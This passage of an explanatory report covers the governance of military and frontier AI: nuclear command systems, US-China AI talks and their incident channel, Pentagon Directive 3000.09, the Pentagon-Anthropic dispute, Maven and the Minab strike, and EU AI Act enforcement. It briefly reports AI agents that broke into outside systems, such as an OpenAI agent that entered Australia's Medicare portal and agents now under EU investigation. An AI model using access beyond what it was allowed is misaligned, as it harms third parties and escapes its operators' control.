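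| US statute, 2024 | Mainly checks on orders and the execution of a president's decision | Sending and carrying out orders |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems as a whole | All four |

A government could keep the 2024 promise of human control even if a software error led it to launch nuclear weapons. For example, software could mistake sunlight for missiles, wrongly count two sensors as independent, and tell a president that an attack is 99% certain. If the president had ten minutes to decide, read the recommended options and ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision.

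Insisting on a human decision is much better than allowing automatic launch, because a person can at least doubt the machine, as Petrov did. But he could do so because he knew the system's weaknesses and what a real attack ought to look like. A president who sees a summary and a percentage has less to go on. We also can't infer from one officer's good judgement how often others would do the same.

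Taking AI out of early warning would not solve the problem either. The 1983 error came from older software, and a better classifier might have prevented it. A more sensible aim is to make sure people can tell when the software is wrong. Systems could show operators which sensors had detected something and which had not, and one source of warning could run on separate software so that a single fault would not affect them all. Commanders could rehearse for false alarms as well as real attacks. Relying on weapons likely to survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, would help even more, because it would relieve leaders of the pressure to launch before enemy warheads land and let them wait for radar to check the warning.

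The 2022 promise is broad enough to include such measures but does not specifically require any of them. Other governments could not easily verify them. States keep the details of their warning systems secret, partly because an enemy who understood the systems could learn how to deceive them, and a software update could change a system the day after an inspection. But a government could safely publish some information, such as whether an analyst must check an AI warning against a separate source before it reaches the leader. Resolution 80/23 invited the nuclear-armed states to disclose this kind of information voluntarily.

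## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that their presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has published a text that makes any of this legally binding, and China's account of the presidents' meeting does not mention military decisions.

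### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese team led by the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and never announced a second round. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

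Donald Trump's administration took up the subject in May 2026, during his state visit to Beijing. Bessent said there that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent discussed AI with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng during trade talks in New York (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

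Bessent and the vice-premier far outrank the officials who met in Geneva, so they can probably get decisions from their presidents faster. But their main business is trade, and either government could hold up work on AI to gain something in a tariff dispute.

### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards, the White House issued a fact sheet and the Chinese Foreign Ministry issued a one-page statement.

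The two governments gave nearly the same account of what they had agreed: a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), while Xinhua reported that it would be "in" November (*Urgent*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because armed forces would probably be the first to hear of an incident involving a drone or a warship.

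The governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. Chinese officials have not adopted it. Two days after the fact sheet came out, a Foreign Ministry spokesman referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). In November, Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report on the next summit used the Chinese for "super intelligence" only when relaying Trump's remarks (杨 and 王, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*).

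The difference could matter if anyone had to apply the agreement. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. By that definition, ordinary targeting software that mistook a ferry for a warship would not cause a "super intelligence incident". Trump most likely just means AI, but the two governments have set up a channel for incidents without publicly agreeing on what technology it covers.

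The two governments also seem to want different things. Before meeting Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

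Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue or any results from one. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not set a separate date for officials to meet, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

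They may have counted the presidents' meeting as the November exchange. The vice-premier who had discussed AI in New York attended, according to 杨 and 王. If that meeting was the exchange, it took place at the highest possible level, but the presidents had trade, Taiwan and several other subjects to discuss and are very unlikely to have compared testing methods.

### What Bessent says the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

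Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the interview, does not include the agreement's text. At one point Bessent said "when it says that both sides agree", as if referring to a document, but neither government is known to have published one.

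China's account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's description, since human control of AI would include military AI, but it doesn't confirm that Xi agreed to anything specific about armed forces. In 2024, by contrast, both governments included the nuclear understanding in their official accounts.

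Trump's description was also looser than Bessent's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and acknowledged that he and Xi had not defined them. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

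Bessent stated two rules in the same interview: no major operation may begin without a human, and humans must take part in *any* military decision the software makes. The first rule allows much more because it covers only the start of major operations. If a general ordered an air campaign and software then picked a thousand targets and sent drones against them, the campaign would comply with the first rule because a human launched it, but it would break the second unless somebody also checked the targets.

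A more serious gap is that the understanding may not cover small actions. If two patrol drones fired on each other near Taiwan, the exchange would not count as a major operation, but it could start a war that neither government wanted. An understanding limited to major actions would leave out such accidents, which the two governments have the strongest shared interest in preventing.

The presidents did put their names to a written text that day, but it was about nuclear war. With Vladimir Putin, they declared that such a war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

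### What a working incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a government server in Shanghai, much as an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026. The two governments would need to have agreed on four things beforehand for a warning to help.

The two governments would need to define an incident, so that officials knew whether an intrusion nobody had ordered counted as one. They would also need to set a threshold of seriousness high enough that recipients didn't start ignoring messages about minor faults, but low enough that officials could use the channel in the confused first hours, when a warning could do the most good. Each government would need a named office with staff on duty at all times. Each would also have to answer the other's questions quickly, because the other side could easily take silence for guilt.

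The governments have made none of these public. Stan pointed out that the White House did not define an incident, and EconoTimes found no public information on the threshold, the staff or what should follow an alert. American officials have given some hints. Before the September summit, they proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent has since spoken of prompt warnings about "serious" incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that he also said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Officials may have settled more in private.

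The duty to answer matters in practice between these two countries. They have had a defence hotline since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call that the Pentagon requested on 4 February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

Even through a well-run channel, a government can share only what it knows. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If the server had been in Shanghai, the US government could not have warned China until OpenAI told it about the breach. China would then have had to decide whether to believe that a company's software had acted on its own, since a government caught spying might make the same claim.

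### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each had to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. An annex listed the teleprinters, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The designers chose written messages, which are easier to translate carefully, so the famous red telephone is a myth.

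The memorandum did not define an emergency or require a reply. Such rules were unnecessary because only the leaders used the link, and they could judge for themselves when a message was worth sending. An AI channel would probably need more detailed rules, since lower-ranking officials would have to decide whether an unusual event on a computer network justified an alert.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a serious crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to help it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. An AI incident channel would similarly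 let each side explain something that the other can see and might mistake for an attack.

The hotline came with no duty to report incidents, so in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to move the hotline to satellites. The link lasted partly because it was cheap and neither side had to give up a weapon. Operators also tested it every hour, so both governments knew it would work when they needed it.

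### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, sometimes steering so close that they collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement to stop the most dangerous behaviour. Ships had to keep well clear of each other and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Pilots had to take the greatest care around the other side's ships and could not perform aerobatics over them. The navies would exchange information about collisions through their attachés in Moscow and Washington, and meet every year to review how the rules were working.

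| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | No binding text published |
| What it covers | Emergencies, as judged by the leaders | Listed manoeuvres, collisions and damage | "Serious" incidents, undefined |
| Who runs it | Permanent staff at each end | The two navies | Not public |
| Main duties | Keep the link working and deliver messages | Follow the rules, report incidents and meet yearly | None published |

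Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The warships were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, and the agreement covered only the high seas.

The agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the end of the Soviet Union, and was still in force fifty years after it was signed. Naval officers, whose own crews were at risk, negotiated and applied it, and they could usually keep political disputes out of their meetings. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. Breaches were also easy to recognise, because a captain could see and photograph a gun turning towards his ship.

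An agreement on AI would lack some of these advantages. An official in Beijing cannot tell from outside why an American program broke into a server, or whether someone told it to. The companies whose software causes an incident would not be parties to the agreement. And the AI talks so far have been part of trade negotiations, whereas the naval officers largely kept politics out of their talks.

### A first step, or words without obligations?

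Those who see the agreement as a first step hope routine contact will help. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way, EconoTimes reported. The hotline also began with a short text and modest duties.

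Sceptics of the agreement can cite American officials. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump has said that he opposes strong regulation of superintelligence. The arrangements cover the two countries that matter most, but they have no known legal force and impose no known concrete duties. Outsiders also cannot check whether either government is complying.

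For now the sceptics have the better case. An incident channel can be useful without strong legal backing, since neither government would gain from a war that software started by mistake, but it has to be operating. The Moscow-Washington hotline was working ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum. As of early December 2026, about ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have announced that the AI channel is open.

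Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they are expected to discuss tariffs and the future of their trade truce. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders could still confirm the Shenzhen understanding in a joint statement, which would at least show what China thinks it agreed to.

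## Which rules bind a country's own armed forces?

The understandings between Washington and Beijing leave each government to decide how its own forces use AI. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Soldiers must obey it, but the department's leaders can rewrite it and waive its strictest procedure. Congress has required the Pentagon to report on these weapons but has not limited them by statute. Britain, France and NATO also rely on policy, while China and Israel have published little about their internal rules. The directive's strictest procedure probably did not apply to the AI software that American forces used to help choose targets in Iran in 2026.

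### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", an omission that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the phrase does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand, by choosing where and when to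 launch the weapon. The loose wording has a practical purpose because the time available for judgement varies, as a ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile while a drone may search for an hour.

Other parts of the directive are more specific than "appropriate", so it is easier to tell when a weapon fails them. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions from the operator. Its controls must show operators what it is doing and give them a clear way to switch its functions off. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts to it.

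The American definitions are also tighter than those in the Geneva draft. They class a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So the owner of a Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, could not argue that people selected its targets by loading its library of signals, because a type of radar is a general class of target.

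### Two reviews for a new weapon

If the US Army wanted a drone that searches a valley for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it recognises, senior officials would have to approve the drone twice.

1. Army officials work out whether the drone needs a senior review. It does, because it picks its own targets and its job is to attack. A working group of policy, technical, legal and military staff can advise them.
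2. Before formal development, three people must approve the drone: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
3. The Army develops the drone and tests it under realistic conditions.
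4. Before the Army can field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They now look for results instead of plans. They also check that the legal review is complete, that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone if it misbehaves, and that someone is monitoring changes in the data it relies on.
5. If the Army later changes the drone's software, targets or surroundings so much that it goes beyond what the officials approved, both reviews start again.

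This process is demanding as written, but every reviewer works for the Pentagon, and the directive does not require them to publish their decisions.

Semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that disable equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming it, are exempt from the senior review. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and other objects to protect bases, crewed ships or deployed drones are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and can step in. All of these weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines or systems that are not weapons.

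The Army's drone could avoid the review if it attacked only launchers that an operator had pointed out. If it also had a mode in which it searched for launchers itself, it would need the review even if nobody planned to use that mode. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to leave the mode out. Commanders are not allowed to add it later without approval, but adding it might take only a software update, and in a war they would be under pressure to install it.

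In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews. Any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, can request a waiver. Even with a waiver, the law of war and the requirement to design for human judgement still apply.

### A directive under revision

A deputy secretary approved the 2023 version, and a defense secretary or president can order a new one at any time. In 2026, both the secretary and the president changed related policy.

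Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 left Directive 3000.09 unchanged but set up a board that could waive requirements that do not come from statute. The directive is one such requirement, though the strategy did not single it out. Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

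He also told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not impose limits stricter than the law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

On 5 June Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a "relatively obscure" document was suddenly at the centre of an argument about using AI to drop bombs. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what he would do if it shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgement. DefenseScoop's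 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

Trump's memorandum also rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI in ways that removed humans from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, which may contain a similar ban. Congress had not enacted the earlier ban, so Trump could remove it on his own.

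### What Congress has put into law

Congress has mostly asked for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists three duties from recent defence authorisation acts, the annual laws that set military policy.

| Act | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain it |
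| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Tell Congress about any waiver of the directive |

Notice of a waiver is due within 30 days and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in the AGORA database of AI laws. The annual reports may have a classified annex, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, so the public may learn much less than the committees do.

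These reporting duties are legally binding, and missing a deadline is a clear breach. They could also have some effect, because a committee that objects to a waiver can hold hearings or cut a programme's funding. But the Pentagon could report everything on time and still field any system it chose. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that Congress has not legislated on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be.

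The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to go further in June 2026. Its draft of the next defence act largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats (Coons and Reed, 2026), and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, a much firmer rule than the statement of policy Congress passed in 2024.

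In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would also keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The change would still matter, because a deputy secretary could no longer abolish the reviews.

The House passed its own version of the defence act on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the policy for autonomous systems and a programme for reporting AI incidents. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to put strong limits in the final act. Congress had not enacted a final act by early December.

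The Pentagon is setting up a headquarters to bring its drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should start operating by October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

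### What other governments have published

No other major military power has published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09's review process. The law of war binds all of them, but none of the governments below appears to have a statute that specifically limits autonomous weapons.

| | What it has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A 2022 policy against weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and 2024 instructions on making military AI dependable | Policy, mandatory inside the defence ministry |
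| France | A refusal to field fully autonomous lethal weapons, with conditions for partly autonomous ones | Policy |
| China | General statements that people must control weapons | Policy in outline; silent on who reviews a weapon and how |
| Israel | Statements that officers, not software, approve targets | Mostly silent; the detailed rules are secret |
| NATO | Six principles for responsible use, adopted in 2021 | Political commitment that each ally applies itself |

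Britain's 2024 instructions, known as JSP 936, most closely resemble the American directive because they assign responsibilities to named posts and require teams to assess an AI system's risks throughout its life. They also cover AI outside weapons. As with the directive, the executive can change them without the legislature's approval.

In 2019, France's defence minister, Florence Parly, promised that no machine would decide on its own to kill. Two years later, the ministry's ethics committee spelled out what the promise allowed. It rejected weapons that could change their own rules or mission without human involvement, but accepted lethal weapons with some autonomy if commanders set limits on the targets, area and duration, which would probably allow France to buy a Harpy.

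The Chinese and Israeli armies may well have strict internal procedures, but outsiders have no text to hold them to. Israel's army has described its Lavender system as a database that analysts consult and insisted that they check each target independently, but it has not published rules on how thorough the check must be. NATO's principles include accountability and the ability to switch a system off. They now apply to NATO's own version of Maven, bought in 2025, which is much like the system American forces used in Iran.

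### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US statutes contained few limits on military AI in early 2026, and one of the most specific limits was in a company's terms. Anthropic's Claude model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company accepted its use for intelligence, planning and most other military work. The two uses it refused were fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

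Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* noted that the directive has no "fully autonomous" category, although its definitions came up in the dispute. Anthropic used the term to mean weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. The directive allows such weapons if they pass review, so the company's terms were stricter than government policy.

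Hegseth wanted the limits replaced with "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth might cancel the contract, declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that he had repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

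On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day and made it formal in early March. The government had designed such designations to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. As a result, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether a supplier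 may keep such limits in a military contract.

The government then extended its position to AI companies in general. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company could block, disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

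### Can a supplier's contract be a safeguard?

The government argues that voters and their representatives should decide how the armed forces fight, and that nobody elected Amodei. It also argues that an officer planning an operation cannot stop to ask a company whether its terms allow the operation, and that a supplier able to switch off its software might do so during a battle. Pentagon officials also said the limits were unnecessary because they had no intention of using Claude for illegal surveillance or letting it fire weapons by itself.

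Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human, and that it knew their weaknesses better than its customer did. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency can lawfully buy scattered records about a person, and AI can now assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company added that its two limits had not yet delayed any mission, and that the government could not sensibly call Claude both a danger to security and essential to it.

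The government is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature, but its argument would be more persuasive if the legislature had set its own limits. Anthropic was refusing to sell a product for two purposes, not claiming a power to decide military policy, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

That freedom also made the contract a weak safeguard. In 2018 Google gave up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, after thousands of employees protested. Other companies took over, and the project grew into the targeting system of 2026. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. It accepted all lawful uses, but published a clause barring its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract applied those policies as they stood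 at the time, so later changes to them could not loosen its limits. That would preserve the 2023 directive's standards for OpenAI's models only, and the directive does not require a human to approve each attack.

Compliance with a contract is also hard to check on a classified network. A company can train its model to refuse some requests, but it may see little of how officers use the answers. Anthropic was in this position within days.

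### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system shows satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers find targets and choose weapons for them. Maven reportedly ran Claude, which the Pentagon still had months to phase out.

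Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Officers had surely prepared many of the targets before the war and could check several at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But if each target needed a careful half-hour check during those 24 hours, more than 20 reviewers would have had to work around the clock.

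One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision on a strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

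These accounts could all be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, Maven might have displayed the entry as designed, and an officer might have approved it. People made the same kind of mistake before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases meant to catch such errors were out of date. Maven may have increased the number of entries to review, leaving less time to question each one. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell whether that happened in Minab.

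The law of war applied, including the customary duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. An honest mistake does not necessarily violate that duty. The legal question is whether officers had the time and means to discover that the building was a school, and whether they ignored someone who told them.

Directive 3000.09 probably had little bearing. If Maven only advises officers, the Pentagon can treat it as something other than a weapon system, which puts it outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Maven would then have to follow the directive's rules on testing and clear controls. But as long as an officer approved each target, it would be semi-autonomous and still exempt from the senior review. In that review, officials must check that someone is monitoring changes in a weapon's data, which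 is the safeguard most relevant to an outdated database.

Anthropic's limits would not have applied either if a human chose to strike. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, but that rule would not have covered such a strike. Five seconds might be enough to stop a weapon heading for the wrong vehicle, but not to find out whether a building's use has changed since someone last updated its file.

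The Pentagon handled a comparable case more openly than the strike on Minab. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military published a redacted investigation within seven months, acknowledged that some personnel had broken the law of war, and disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after that strike.

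## Which laws bind AI developers and chip sellers?

Companies that build frontier models have enforceable legal duties in the European Union, California and China, and will have them in New York from January 2027. The United States has no federal law on the safety of these models, but it restricts who may buy the chips that developers need, and it enforces those restrictions more strictly than any other rule on AI and security. None of these laws governs how armies use AI, and the main European texts exclude defence.

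### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices the law bans, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The law also regulates high-risk uses such as marking exams and sorting job applications.

The act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a private contractor. Software that picks targets for French artillery is therefore exempt. If the police later used the same software to watch a demonstration, the exemption would no longer cover it.

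Under the EU's treaties, each member state keeps sole responsibility for its national security, so EU legislators had limited power to legislate on it. They gave a further reason in the preamble, that public international law was the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force. Governments have since held two more years of talks in Geneva without starting to negotiate an international law on such use.

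The act's chapter on general-purpose models matters most for international security. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

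A code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 explains how developers can meet the act's duties. Developers who sign it must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of large numbers of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still meet the act's duties by other means.

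### What Europe delayed and what it enforces

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that its AI Office has since been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with €50 billion in annual sales could owe up to €1.5 billion.

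The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, but the duties on frontier models kept their original dates. Member states gave their final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

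The EU has begun enforcing those duties. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

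The Commission does not appear to have fined either company as of early December. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models from some of the richest companies in the world.

### Does the act cover a model that is still in testing?

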